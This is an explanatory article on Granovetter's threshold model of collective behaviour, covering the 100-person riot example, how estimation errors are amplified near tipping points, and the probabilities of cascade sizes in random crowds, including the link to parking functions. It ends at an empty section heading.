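# How small errors in estimated thresholds change the predictions of Granovetter's threshold model

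## What does Granovetter's riot example show?

The threshold model is a mathematical model of collective behaviour in which what each person does depends on how many others are already doing it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter set it out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (American Journal of Sociology, 1978). The model uses each person's disposition to act to calculate how many people end up acting. Its best-known illustration compares two imaginary crowds of 100 people that differ in a single member. Everyone riots in the first crowd, but only one person riots in the second.

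Macy and Evtushenko (2020) report in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that Granovetter's article had been cited more than 5,000 times, and they return to it for a possible explanation of why collective behaviour is so hard to predict. How well the riot example supports that explanation depends on what one takes the example to show.

### Thresholds and where the idea came from

The model covers binary decisions, such as whether to join a riot, go on strike or leave a boring lecture, where the costs and benefits depend partly on how many others make the same choice. Joining a riot becomes less risky as the riot grows, for example, because the police are less likely to catch any one participant. Granovetter assumes that people weigh the costs and benefits as they perceive them, and that the result differs from person to person. A person's threshold is the number or share of others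 who must act before the perceived benefits begin to exceed the perceived costs and that person acts too. An instigator has a threshold of zero and will riot even when nobody else has. Someone who would never join is given a threshold of 100 per cent.

Two people with a threshold of 30 may have quite different politics, one angry but cautious, the other mild but fearless. A threshold is not a moral opinion either. Granovetter cites the criminologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom thought it wrong to break the law and did not much want to. They had low thresholds despite their disapproval, because they would lose status if they held back once others had joined in. A person's threshold can also change from one riot to the next, since one may look more dangerous or more exciting than another. The model requires only that it stay fixed while the process runs. The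 simple model also assumes that once joining becomes worthwhile for someone, it stays worthwhile as numbers rise. A more complicated model is needed to represent a cautious rioter who joins at 50 per cent but leaves at 90 per cent for fear of reprisals.

Granovetter took the idea of thresholds from Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's models of residential segregation from the early 1970s, each household had a threshold for leaving its neighbourhood, which depended on how many neighbours of its own colour had left. Schelling showed that people who would tolerate a fair amount of mixing could still end up living apart. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, a survey of these models, credits Granovetter with adding the dynamics. Schelling's general treatment of 1978 looked for the levels, possibly several, at which participation could settle. Granovetter asked which of them a group reaches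 when it starts with nobody acting, and found that a slight change in who is present can change that level sharply.

### One hundred people in a square

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are milling around in a square. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins. That makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins. Each new rioter raises the count by one, which is exactly enough for the next person to join. A chain like this, in which each agent's action satisfies the thresholds of further agents, is called a cascade. Here it continues until all 100 people are rioting.

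Now suppose someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1. The instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting before joining, so the riot ends with one participant and 99 onlookers. The replacement raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

A gap at any threshold stops the riot, and threshold 1 is special only because the gap comes so early. If the person with threshold k has it raised by one, the k people with thresholds from 0 to k−1 still join. Everyone else now needs to see at least k+1 rioters, so the riot stops at k people. Raising the threshold by ten or fifty would have the same effect, because in each case no one has a threshold of k.

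Lowering person k's threshold never stops the riot, because k joins earlier and everyone who comes later sees at least as many rioters as they otherwise would.

| Change to the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99 | Average threshold | Final number of rioters |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.50 | 100 |
| Threshold 0 becomes 1 | 49.51 | 0 |
| Threshold 1 becomes 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| Threshold 50 becomes 51 | 49.51 | 50 |
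| Threshold 99 becomes 100 | 49.51 | 99 |
| Threshold 50 becomes 49 | 49.49 | 100 |

Raising any one person's threshold in the first crowd would therefore prevent a full riot. More generally, according to Macy and Evtushenko, a cascade can reach all N members of a group only if, for every whole number L from 0 to N−1, more than L people have thresholds of L or less. In the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99, the number of such people is L+1 at every L, which is the minimum, so the condition fails if that number drops by one at any L. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) describes the same condition as a sequence of tests. The first recruit must be willing to join one active person, the second must be willing to join two, and so on. A single failure ends the process, no matter how many people would have passed the later tests.

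A person can be necessary for the full riot and still have little effect on its size. Raising threshold 99 by one unit keeps one person out, while raising threshold 1 by one unit keeps out 99. An observer who knew that one of the hundred thresholds was a unit higher, but not which one, could therefore predict almost nothing about the riot's size, because any size from 0 to 99 would be equally likely. Macy and Evtushenko simulated something close to this, with 100 crowds that each had one gap at a random place in the thresholds. Final participation was spread evenly across the range, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

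An observer cannot predict the outcome from the average threshold alone. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) uses a model of this kind to study how institutions lead ordinary members into harmful conduct, and illustrates the point with ten agents. If there is one agent at each threshold from 0 to 9, all ten act. If five agents have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, the average is still 4.5, but only the first five act, because the others would each need nine agents to act before them. A crowd with a lower average threshold can also riot less. If everyone has a threshold of 1, people are far more willing to riot than in Granovetter's crowd, but nobody does, because nobody is willing to start.

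These cases are constructed. Granovetter calls his own example simple-minded, and a real crowd is very unlikely to have perfectly evenly spaced thresholds. But he found a similar jump when thresholds followed a normal distribution, so the effect does not depend on even spacing.

### The recursion and the 45-degree diagram

Following people one at a time becomes tedious in larger or less regular groups. Granovetter gives a rule for any distribution, and credits it to his co-worker Christopher Winship. Let F(x) be the cumulative distribution of thresholds, meaning the share of the group whose threshold is at most x, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by step t. The people acting at the next step are exactly those whose thresholds the current level satisfies. Hence

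r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

Both crowds start at r(0) = 0. In the first, F(0) = 0.01 because one person in a hundred has a threshold of zero. Then F(0.01) = 0.02, F(0.02) = 0.03, and so on, until participation reaches F(0.99) = 1 after 100 steps and stays there. In the second crowd, F(0) is also 0.01, but F(0.01) is still 0.01 because only the instigator has a threshold of 1 per cent or less. Participation has reached an equilibrium, a level r at which F(r) = r and nobody else joins.

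The two crowds' cumulative threshold distributions, F, differ only between 1 and 2 per cent, and only by one percentage point. That difference is enough to reduce the riot from 100 people to one.

The calculation can also be done by hand on a graph of F(x) against x, with a 45-degree diagonal where F(x) = x. A vertical line from the current level of participation on the horizontal axis meets the curve at a height equal to the level at the next step. A horizontal line from that point to the diagonal turns the height back into a horizontal position, and a vertical line from there to the curve gives the following level. Participation climbs as long as the curve lies above the diagonal, and it stops where the two first meet. If the curve is smooth, this is the first place where F crosses the diagonal from above. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*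 (2019) adds that equilibria where F crosses from above are stable and all others are unstable. After a small disturbance, participation returns to a stable equilibrium but moves away from an unstable one.

On this diagram, the first crowd's curve is a staircase that stays one person above the diagonal until they meet at the top corner. The second crowd's staircase touches the diagonal at one rioter, then rises above it and meets it again at 100, so this crowd has two equilibria. If a passing stranger had thrown a second stone, the two people with threshold 2 would have joined, and then everyone else would have followed.

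The diagram also shows why the ladder of thresholds is so sensitive to small changes. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) examines the limit as the population grows indefinitely. If thresholds are spread evenly, F(x) equals x everywhere, so the curve lies on the diagonal and every level of participation is an equilibrium. Granovetter's crowd is a small version of this borderline case, with the curve only one person above the diagonal.

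### Inferring dispositions and predicting outcomes

Granovetter concluded from the example that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." He imagined how newspapers would report the two events. The first story would describe "a crowd of radicals", and the second would describe a demented troublemaker and a group of solid citizens looking on. Both reporters would have judged the crowd's character by the size of the riot, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in each crowd. Granovetter was criticizing sociologists who assumed that when most of a crowd acts, most of its members must have come to share a norm.

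Crowds with very different thresholds can produce riots of the same size, so even an exact count of the rioters is not enough to distinguish them. A crowd with thresholds 0 to 99 produces a riot of 100, but so would 100 instigators. If only one person in a crowd of 100 riots, the crowd had one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1. The other 99 may all have had a threshold of 2, or they may all have been people who would never riot.

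The ambiguity in inferring dispositions from an outcome does not arise when predicting an outcome from dispositions, which was the model's declared aim. The model is deterministic, so exact thresholds yield only one outcome. But errors in measuring those thresholds can make the prediction wrong. If a forecaster surveyed the second crowd and recorded a threshold of 1 for one of the two people whose threshold was 2, they would predict 100 rioters, but only one person would riot.

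Granovetter's riot example shows that in some groups, an error of one unit in one threshold out of a hundred is enough to ruin the forecast. It does not show how common such groups are or how large the errors in real measurements would be, and both matter more to a forecaster than the worst case does. Granovetter expected that even imperfectly measured thresholds might give good predictions in groups whose equilibria were highly stable.

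### Hidden dissent and groups of AI agents

Political revolutions are harder to analyze than the crowd in the square because citizens may hide their dispositions. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) builds a theory of revolution on this behavior, which it calls preference falsification: expressing in public a preference that differs from the one a person would express in a secret ballot. A citizen who dislikes the government weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of compromising their own integrity. Siding with the opposition becomes more rewarding as the opposition appears larger. Each citizen therefore has a threshold, the apparent size of the opposition at which they would join it, and this threshold is lower for citizens who privately dislike the government more.

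In one of Kuran's examples, the government has unanimous public support and could keep it indefinitely. But if people came to expect that more than 20 per cent of the public would side with the opposition, public support would shift entirely to the opposition. From outside, such a society looks the same as a contented one. Kuran's main historical case is Iran, where a CIA study of September 1977 judged the Shah's position very secure, 16 months before the monarchy fell. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the argument to Eastern Europe and predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. Surprise alone is weak evidence for the theory, since observers can miss a revolution for many other reasons. But the theory does give reason to distrust what people say about their own thresholds, since those closest to acting may have the most to lose by admitting it.

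Researchers have applied threshold models to groups of AI agents because the agents' responses are easier to measure than people's. These agents are programs, built on large language models, that act on a user's behalf and increasingly deal with one another. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studies agents that decide whether to share a social media post after learning how many of the accounts they follow have shared it, which is a binary choice like those in Granovetter's model. Outside small controlled experiments, researchers mostly have to infer people's responses from observational data. With a language model, they can describe the situation in a prompt, repeat it as often as they like, and change one detail at a time. Baumann and Starnini prompted the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number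 of sharing contacts. This gave them a response function, the measured probability that an agent acts given how many others it sees acting. They also point out that an agent behaves the same way in a measurement as in a population if it receives the same prompt, whereas people may behave differently in a laboratory and outside it. The measurement prompt therefore has to contain whatever the agent will respond to in the group.

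## When does a small error change the outcome?

A survey of people's thresholds never recovers the cumulative distribution F(x) exactly, because some respondents misjudge their own thresholds and the survey misses other people. The estimated curve therefore lies slightly above or below the true one. The forecaster predicts the level of participation at which the estimated curve first meets the 45-degree line. An error of one percentage point in the curve may move that meeting point by one percentage point or from one end of the diagram to the other. The size of the shift depends on the slope of the curve where it meets the 45-degree line and on how close the curve comes to the line elsewhere.

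### The amplification factor

Let r be the true equilibrium, so that F(r) = r, and let the estimated curve be F(x) + h(x), where h(x) is a small error. The estimated curve has a slightly different equilibrium, r + d, which satisfies

r + d = F(r + d) + h(r + d).

When d is small, F(r + d) is close to F(r) + f(r)d, where f is the density of thresholds and therefore the slope of F. The error hardly changes over so short a distance, so h(r + d) is close to h(r). Since F(r) equals r, those two terms cancel and leave d = f(r)d + h(r), or

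d = h(r) / (1 − f(r)).

The amplification factor is 1/(1 − f(r)). It gives the error in the predicted outcome for each unit of error in F.

Following the crowd step by step gives the same answer. Suppose f = 0.5 near the equilibrium, so that each extra percentage point of participation meets the thresholds of another half a per cent of the crowd. If a survey overstates the share of willing people by one point, the forecast starts with one point too many rioters. They draw in another half point, who draw in a quarter, and so on, so the forecast ends up 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 points too high.

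| Density f at the equilibrium | Amplification factor | Error in the outcome if F is wrong by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 points |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 point |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 points |

The formula holds only for small errors. With f = 0.99 and an error of one point, it gives a shift of 100 points, but the shift would be that large only if the density stayed at 0.99 across the whole range.

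Only the error at r appears in the formula. If a crowd settles at 5 per cent, a survey can be badly wrong about people with thresholds of 60 per cent and still predict the right number of rioters. It has to be accurate about people with thresholds near 5 per cent, and accurate enough about those with lower thresholds that the predicted cascade doesn't stop early. In later work with Bianca Ishikawa, Fontanari finds that the same divisor, 1 minus the slope, applies to another kind of error, the chance difference between a finite group and the population its members come from.

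The riot example is extreme because its thresholds are evenly spread, which makes f = 1 at every level. The divisor is then zero, so the amplification factor has no finite value. Fontanari describes a family of distributions, F(x) = x^α, in which α = 1 gives evenly spread thresholds and a lower α means more people have low thresholds. In an infinitely large population, a tiny initial spark dies out for any α above 1 and spreads to everyone for any α below 1. The curves for α = 1.05 and α = 0.95 both stay within two percentage points of the diagonal, but the model predicts no riot for the first and a riot that everyone joins for the second.

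Ishikawa and Fontanari map the outcomes for a broader family, the beta distributions, which have one parameter for the share of people with low thresholds and another for the share with high thresholds. When almost nobody acts at the start, the map has three regions: nobody acts, part of the population acts, or everyone acts. All three regions meet at a single point, the uniform distribution, so an arbitrarily small change in the shape of that distribution can lead to any of the three outcomes.

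### Stable crossings, unstable crossings and tangency

The slope of F also determines whether participation returns to an equilibrium r after a disturbance. If participation moves from r to r + d, the next step takes it to about r + f(r)d, where f(r) is the slope of F at r. With f(r) = 0.5, the disturbance halves at every step and soon disappears, while with f(r) = 1.5 it grows by half each time. Granovetter and Soong (1986), in *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, therefore give f(r) < 1 as the condition for a stable equilibrium in Granovetter's model. F meets this condition where it crosses the 45-degree line from above, but not where it crosses from below.

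An unstable equilibrium marks a boundary between outcomes and is never the final outcome itself. *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (Dodds, 2017) gives an example in which most people have middling thresholds and very few are either gullible or stubborn. The curve crosses the diagonal from below somewhere in the middle, and the share of people at that crossing is the critical mass. If advertising or another outside push gets more than this share to adopt a behaviour, imitation spreads it to nearly everyone, but if fewer adopt it, it dies out.

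Granovetter and Soong apply the model to a new product that people are more willing to buy when others have bought it. A lower price lowers everyone's threshold, which raises the cumulative threshold curve. As the price falls, the stable crossing at the low end moves up the diagonal, and sales rise a little with each cut. The unstable crossing above it moves down. At one price, the tipping point, the two crossings merge and the curve touches the diagonal there without crossing it. If the price falls any further, the low equilibrium disappears and sales jump to the whole population. Sales volumes between the touching point and the whole population are not stable at any price.

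Granovetter and Soong point out that a seller who knew this could cut the price until sales passed the unstable crossing, then restore it without losing the new customers. The same price could then go with two very different levels of sales. Knowing the thresholds exactly would not be enough to predict which, because the outcome also depends on where sales started. This complication does not arise for Granovetter's crowds, which always start with nobody taking part.

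Close to the tipping point a little algebra shows how fast the equilibrium moves. The curve dips below the diagonal between the stable and the unstable crossing. Let m be its greatest depth, and let r* be the level at which it reaches that depth, where its slope is exactly 1. Near r* the curve is approximately a parabola,

F(x) = x − m + (c/2)(x − r*)²,

where c is the rate at which the density is rising. Setting F(x) = x gives two solutions, r* − √(2m/c) for the stable crossing and r* + √(2m/c) for the unstable one. The equilibrium's distance from r* is thus proportional to the square root of m. When the dip has shrunk to a hundredth of its former depth, the equilibrium still has a tenth of the distance left to go, and it covers that tenth during the last hundredth of the change. The slope at the stable crossing is 1 − √(2cm), so the amplification factor there is 1/√(2cm), which grows without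 limit as the dip disappears.

The depth m is also the margin of the prediction, the smallest shift in F(x) that would change the predicted outcome from a small cascade to a large one, or the reverse. If the true curve lies above the estimated one by less than m, the forecaster correctly predicts a small cascade but underestimates the number of participants. If the true curve lies above the estimated one by more than m throughout the dip, the cascade continues past it.

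Ishikawa and Fontanari work out a case in which the square root is easy to see. Some of the population are instigators, and everyone else's thresholds follow a symmetrical hump-shaped distribution with F(x) = 3x² − 2x³. With 5 per cent instigators, participation settles at 6 per cent of the population. With 10 per cent it settles at about 17 per cent, and with 11 per cent at just over 22 per cent. The tipping point comes when instigators make up one ninth of the population, or 11.1 per cent. Participation is then 25 per cent, and any further increase in instigators brings in everyone. Adding the last tenth of a percentage point of instigators before the tipping point raises participation by more than two and a half points.

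### One hundred people with normal thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* shows the same behaviour in a second example, where the thresholds of 100 people follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25. Anyone with a threshold below zero counts as an instigator. As Granovetter increased the standard deviation and kept the mean fixed, the equilibrium number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2. At still larger standard deviations it declined slowly towards 50, because in the limit half the crowd would riot unprompted and the other half would never join.

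The reason is again a tangency. When the standard deviation is small, the curve crosses the diagonal three times, first at a low level, then higher up from below, and finally near the top. As the standard deviation increases, the first two crossings approach each other. They merge at a standard deviation of 12.22, where the curve touches the diagonal at 6.2 per cent. Above 12.22, only the crossing near the top remains. Solving F(r) = r for several standard deviations gives the following values.

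| Standard deviation | Instigators (%) | Predicted rioters (%) | Amplification factor | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.34 |
| 12.2 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 11 | 0.03 |
| 13 | 2.7 | nearly 100 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The margin is how far the curve lies below the diagonal at the point in the dip where the curve's slope is 1. At a standard deviation of 11, that point is at a participation level of 7.34 per cent. Only 5.42 per cent of people have thresholds that low, so the margin is 1.92 points. At a standard deviation of 12, the point is at 6.40 per cent and 6.06 per cent of people have thresholds that low, so the margin is 0.34 points. In a crowd of 1,000 that fitted these curves closely, replacing about 20 reluctant people with instigators would set off a full riot at a standard deviation of 11, and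 replacing four would be enough at 12.

The margin shrinks much faster than the forecast changes. When the standard deviation of the thresholds rises from 11 to 12, the predicted riot grows from 1.7 to 4.0 per cent of the crowd, but the margin falls by more than four fifths. An observer would see a few troublemakers and many bystanders in both cases. From 12 to 12.2, the margin falls to a tenth of its value at 12 and the amplification factor roughly triples, as the square-root rule predicts.

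Granovetter could explain the jump mathematically but not sociologically. A slight change in a crowd's make-up or situation could move the standard deviation past the critical value, and the change would look so small compared with its effect that nobody would think of it as the cause.

The last row of the table shows why a forecaster needs both the amplification factor and the margin. At a standard deviation of 13, the predicted riot includes nearly everyone and the amplification factor is 1.0, so a small error near the top of the curve would barely affect the predicted size. But the margin is only 1.2 points, because the curve is only that far above the diagonal at about 5.5 per cent, a level the cascade has to pass on its way up. If the true curve were 1.2 points lower there, the riot would stop at that level. The amplification factor measures how far wrong the predicted size is likely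 to be if the cascade reaches the expected equilibrium, but whether it gets there depends on the margin.

An error at a single level can falsify a prediction of a large cascade, because the curve must stay above the diagonal at every level along the way. The riot of 100 is the most exposed case, since each step succeeds by a margin of one person. A prediction that a cascade will stay small is wrong only if the true curve is above the diagonal along the entire dip. At a standard deviation of 11, the dip runs from 1.7 to about 12 per cent. A cluster of unexpectedly willing people at one point in that range would make the dip shallower there, but the cascade would still stop below or above that point.

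### Is such sensitivity typical?

Macy and Evtushenko call evenly spread thresholds empirically implausible, and their simulations suggest that normal distributions are seldom so sensitive. They drew 100 crowds of 100 people for each combination of mean and standard deviation between 0 and 99. When individual thresholds were fixed, crowds drawn from the same distribution had very different outcomes only along a thin boundary between the combinations that produced large cascades and those that produced almost none. On either side of this boundary, small differences in who was present had little effect on how many people acted.

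The width of the sensitive region can be calculated for Granovetter's normal distribution. Raising everyone's threshold by one point shifts the curve one point to the right. Where its slope is 1, this lowers the curve by exactly one point relative to the diagonal, so each point added to the mean adds a point to the margin of a small cascade. With a standard deviation of 12.2, the tipping point is at a mean of almost exactly 25, so a crowd with a mean of 30 has a margin of five points and one with a mean of 40 has a margin of fifteen. The margin is below two points only for means between about 23 and 27, which is 4 per cent of the range from 0 to 100.

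Some threshold distributions have no tipping point. In *Discrete Choices under Social Influence*, Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007) derive the condition for a tipping point to exist in any smooth distribution with a single peak. In their model, customers differ in how much they like a product, and all of them value it more when more people buy it. A customer's threshold is the share of buyers at which the product becomes worth its price. If tastes vary widely compared with the strength of social influence, each price has only one equilibrium and sales change continuously with price. Sales can jump only if there are several equilibria, which requires the ratio of social influence to the spread of tastes to exceed a critical value that depends on the height of the distribution's peak.

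A jump is possible only if F is steeper than 1 somewhere, because otherwise F can never cross the diagonal from below. A normal distribution is steep enough only if its standard deviation is less than about 40 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 50 points and a mean of 25, the model predicts that about 90 per cent of the crowd will riot, with an amplification factor of 1.5. No change in the mean could produce a jump in that crowd or raise its amplification factor above 5. Gordon and colleagues treat the uniform distribution separately as a degenerate case, because its density is constant instead of having a single peak.

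Granovetter anticipated the objection that the riot example was too special. He wrote that the results for normal thresholds show that paradoxical outcomes are "not limited to special distributions such as the uniform". He chose the normal distribution because it might describe populations in which nothing in particular distorts people's preferences. Granovetter and Soong add that a wide class of distributions in which most people have moderate thresholds also gives several crossings. These results show that tipping points are common among plausible families of distributions, but not that a given group is likely to be near one, which Granovetter did not claim. He described the equilibria as highly unstable only for the uniform distribution and for the normal distribution near its critical standard deviation, and most normal distributions are not near that value.

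The two positions are compatible, and the case for rarity is stronger if the question is about a group picked at random. But treating every mean as equally likely is just a convenient way of counting, and real groups may be distributed quite differently. Changing conditions can also bring a group to its tipping point. A firm that keeps cutting its price, or a crowd that slowly grows angrier, will eventually pass through the tangency if there is one. Sensitivity may therefore be rare at any given moment but hard to avoid over a longer period. It is also likely to be overrepresented among the cases that forecasters care about, since few people need a forecast for a crowd that is far from rioting.

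Marc Wiedermann and colleagues raise a different objection in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*. Because thresholds are hard to estimate, researchers usually assume they follow a bell curve, which tends to make the model predict that either nobody acts or everybody does. Both predictions are unrealistic for most collective action. The table above largely shows this all-or-nothing pattern. At standard deviations of 10 and 11, the cascade adds hardly anyone to the instigators, and at 13 it includes almost the whole crowd. Granovetter's result of six rioters occurs only in a narrow range just before the jump. Partial participation returns when thresholds are spread very widely, but many people then act or refuse regardless of what others do.

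If the objection is right, part of the model's apparent sensitivity comes from the distributions that researchers put into it. Wiedermann and colleagues propose to divide the population into people who will certainly act, people who may act depending on others, and people who will never act. If a is the share who certainly act and c is the share who may, the recursion becomes

r(t+1) = a + cF(r(t)),

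where F now describes the thresholds of the undecided people. Participation always ends up between a and a + c, so the outcome can no longer be nobody or everybody unless one of the groups is empty.

The change also makes the outcome less sensitive, because it multiplies the slope of the curve by c. With evenly spread thresholds, if 1 per cent of the population will certainly act, 10 per cent will never act and 89 per cent are undecided, the equilibrium is 0.01/(1 − 0.89), or about 9 per cent, and the amplification factor is also about 9. If half the population will never act, the equilibrium falls to 2 per cent and the amplification factor to 2. The infinite sensitivity of the evenly spread case depends on practically nobody refusing to join under any circumstances.

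The revised model still has tipping points, but they need stronger conditions. Wiedermann and colleagues derived a threshold distribution from simulated networks in which undecided people watched an average of ten neighbours, and then varied the sizes of the groups. Participation jumped when the people certain to act made up somewhere between 15 and 22 per cent of the population, but only if more than about half the population was willing to act. With fewer potential participants, participation rose smoothly as the number of people certain to act increased. Applied to the new curve, the work of Gordon and colleagues implies that a jump is possible only if c times the highest density of thresholds among the undecided is greater than 1.

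## If the population's thresholds are known exactly, can one crowd's behaviour be predicted?

A forecaster may know exactly how thresholds vary across a city and still not know who will be in a particular crowd. A crowd of 100 is a small sample of the city, and its thresholds will differ from those of another such crowd. These differences between random samples from the same population are known as sampling variation. A better survey of the city cannot remove them, because they would exist even if the forecaster's F(x) contained no error.

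### Random crowds from the same city

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* includes a calculation for a large city in which 1 per cent of people have a threshold of 0, 1 per cent have a threshold of 1 per cent, and so on up to 99 per cent. Crowds of exactly 100 sometimes gather, each a random sample of the residents. A crowd with exactly the same mix of thresholds as the city would be the crowd from the riot example, and everyone in it would riot.

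Most crowds of 100 drawn from the city don't have exactly the city's mix of thresholds. Each member has a 99 per cent chance of not being an instigator, so the chance that a crowd contains no instigator, and nobody riots, is 0.99^100, or 0.37. The chance that it contains exactly one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1, so that only the instigator riots, is 0.14. About half of all crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, even though the model predicts that everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly.

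Granovetter inferred that of two cities with identical thresholds, one may have a large riot and the other may not. An investigator who looked for the cause in differences between the cities would find either nothing or something irrelevant. Two crowds in the same city a month apart may also behave differently, even if nothing has changed in between.

Granovetter used this reasoning to reinterpret a finding by the sociologist Seymour Spilerman, who had studied racial disorders in American cities from 1961 to 1968. The size of a city's black population was the only characteristic that strongly predicted its disorders, with a much weaker effect for region. Granovetter supposed that larger populations have more incidents at which a crowd gathers, and that each incident has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a large riot. A city with one incident then has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a large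 riot, but a city with ten incidents has only a 35 per cent chance. The correlation appears even though the distribution of thresholds is the same in every city. This is only a possible mechanism, because the 10 per cent is an invented figure and Spilerman had also proposed that a larger community can mobilize more people. But it shows how a forecaster who knew the distribution exactly could predict how often crowds will riot, even without being able to predict whether the next one will.

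Granovetter conceded that it is hard to believe every crowd is a random sample. People who come to a protest are probably angrier than those who stay at home. This is easy to correct by having F describe the people likely to come instead of the whole city. A bigger problem is that people arrive with friends. If friends have similar thresholds, a crowd of 100 contains fewer than 100 independent draws, and crowds will differ from one another more than the calculation implies.

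### The chance of stopping at exactly k people

Granovetter calculated the probabilities of only the two smallest outcomes. In June 2026 Fontanari gave an exact formula for the probability of every outcome, for any threshold distribution F. The formula applies to a slightly different crowd, in which one of the N members is certain to be an instigator and the other N − 1 have thresholds drawn independently from F.

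Suppose the cascade ends with k people, including the instigator. The k − 1 recruits must have been able to join one at a time. Write their thresholds as shares of the crowd and put them in increasing order, X(1), X(2) and so on. Then the condition is

X(j) ≤ j/N for every j from 1 to k − 1.

Let Q(k) be the probability that k − 1 people chosen in advance meet this condition. The probability that the cascade stops at exactly k is

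P(k) = C(N − 1, k − 1) × Q(k) × [1 − F(k/N)]^(N − k).

The factor C(N − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the recruits from the N − 1 people available. Q(k) is the chance that a given set of recruits can join in sequence without a gap. The last factor is the chance that all N − k remaining people have thresholds above k/N, so none of them joins when participation reaches k.

Q(k) is the difficult part, because the recruits' thresholds must let them join one after another. Two recruits must both have thresholds of at most 2/N, which has a probability of 4/N² if thresholds are drawn from an even spread. But if both thresholds lie between 1/N and 2/N, neither recruit joins, because each needs the other to join first. That case has a probability of 1/N², so Q(3) = 3/N². Fontanari proved that, in general, Q(k) = k^(k−2)/N^(k−1) for evenly spread thresholds.

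In a crowd of 100, this gives a 37 per cent chance that the instigator riots alone, a 14 per cent chance that the riot stops at two people and an 8 per cent chance that it stops at three. The chance that everyone joins is exactly 1/N in a crowd of N people, or 1 per cent here.

The average share of the crowd that riots is about √(π/(2N)), which is 12.5 per cent for a crowd of N = 100 people (adding up the exact probabilities gives 12.2 per cent). A forecast of about 12 rioters would match this average but be wrong for nearly every crowd. Half of the crowds stop at one or two rioters, while about 8 per cent reach 50 or more, and those large riots account for more than half of the average.

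### Riots and parked cars

In November 2026 Fontanari returned to the model in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, which connects the evenly spread case to a well-known problem about parking. One after another, n drivers enter a one-way street with n spaces. Each driver takes their preferred space if it is free, or the next free space further along if it isn't. If all the drivers find a space, mathematicians call their list of preferences a parking function. Alan Konheim and Benjamin Weiss introduced the idea in 1966 to study a method of storing data in computers.

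Every driver can park exactly when at least one prefers space 1, at least two prefer space 1 or 2, at least three prefer one of the first three, and so on. Diaconis and Hicks (2016), in *Probabilizing Parking Functions*, divide these counts by n and obtain F(x) ≥ x, where F is now the cumulative distribution of the preferences. If a person with threshold k is treated as a driver who prefers space k + 1, everyone riots if and only if everyone parks. A riot that stops early corresponds to a space that nobody fills, with too many drivers competing for the spaces beyond it.

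The parking version makes the probabilities easy to find. *Parking functions* (Kenyon and Yin, 2021) presents an argument that goes back to Henry Pollak, in which the street becomes a circle. In Fontanari's crowd, the instigator is already rioting and the 99 others have thresholds from 1 to 100, which here stand for their preferred spaces on a circular road with 100 spaces. The 99 cars always find room and leave one space empty. If that is space 100, nobody wanted it and nobody drove past it, so all 99 cars would also have fitted into a straight street with 99 spaces, which corresponds to everyone rioting. Each space on the circle is equally likely to be the empty one, so the chance that everyone riots is 1 in 100.

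Granovetter's random crowds have no guaranteed instigator, so all 100 members are drivers, and each prefers one of spaces 1 to 100. If the street had a 101st space, which drivers could also prefer, and were bent into a circle, there would be 101^100 possible lists of preferences. One in 101 of these would leave the extra space empty, which makes 101^99 lists in which everyone can park on the original street. That street has 100^100 possible lists, so the chance that all 100 people riot is 101^99/100^100, or about 2.7 per cent. For a large crowd of n people, Diaconis and Hicks approximate this chance as e/n, where e is about 2.718.

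| | Granovetter's random crowd of 100 | Fontanari's crowd of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of instigators | Varies, one on average | Exactly one |
| Thresholds of everyone else | 1 to 99 | 1 to 100 |
| Most likely outcome | Nobody riots (37%) | The instigator riots alone (37%) |
| Next most likely outcome | One rioter (14%) | Two rioters (14%) |
| Everyone riots | 2.7% | 1% |

A full riot is less likely in Fontanari's crowd, despite its guaranteed instigator, because the crowd can include people with a threshold of 100. Such a person can never join a riot in a crowd of 100, because there are only 99 other people in it. Fontanari's crowd has no such member only 37 per cent of the time, and in those cases its chance of a full riot is also 2.7 per cent. Guaranteeing an instigator makes almost no difference on average. Without the guarantee, some crowds have no instigator and no chance of a riot,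 but others have several, and a crowd with three instigators has about an 8 per cent chance of a full riot.

The results of Diaconis and Hicks also imply that the crowds in which everyone riots contain two instigators on average, compared with one in an ordinary random crowd. The average threshold in these crowds is about five points lower than the city's. For most thresholds, they have about as many people with that threshold as any other crowd, so it would be hard to tell from a summary of their members that everyone will riot.

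### Are larger groups more predictable?

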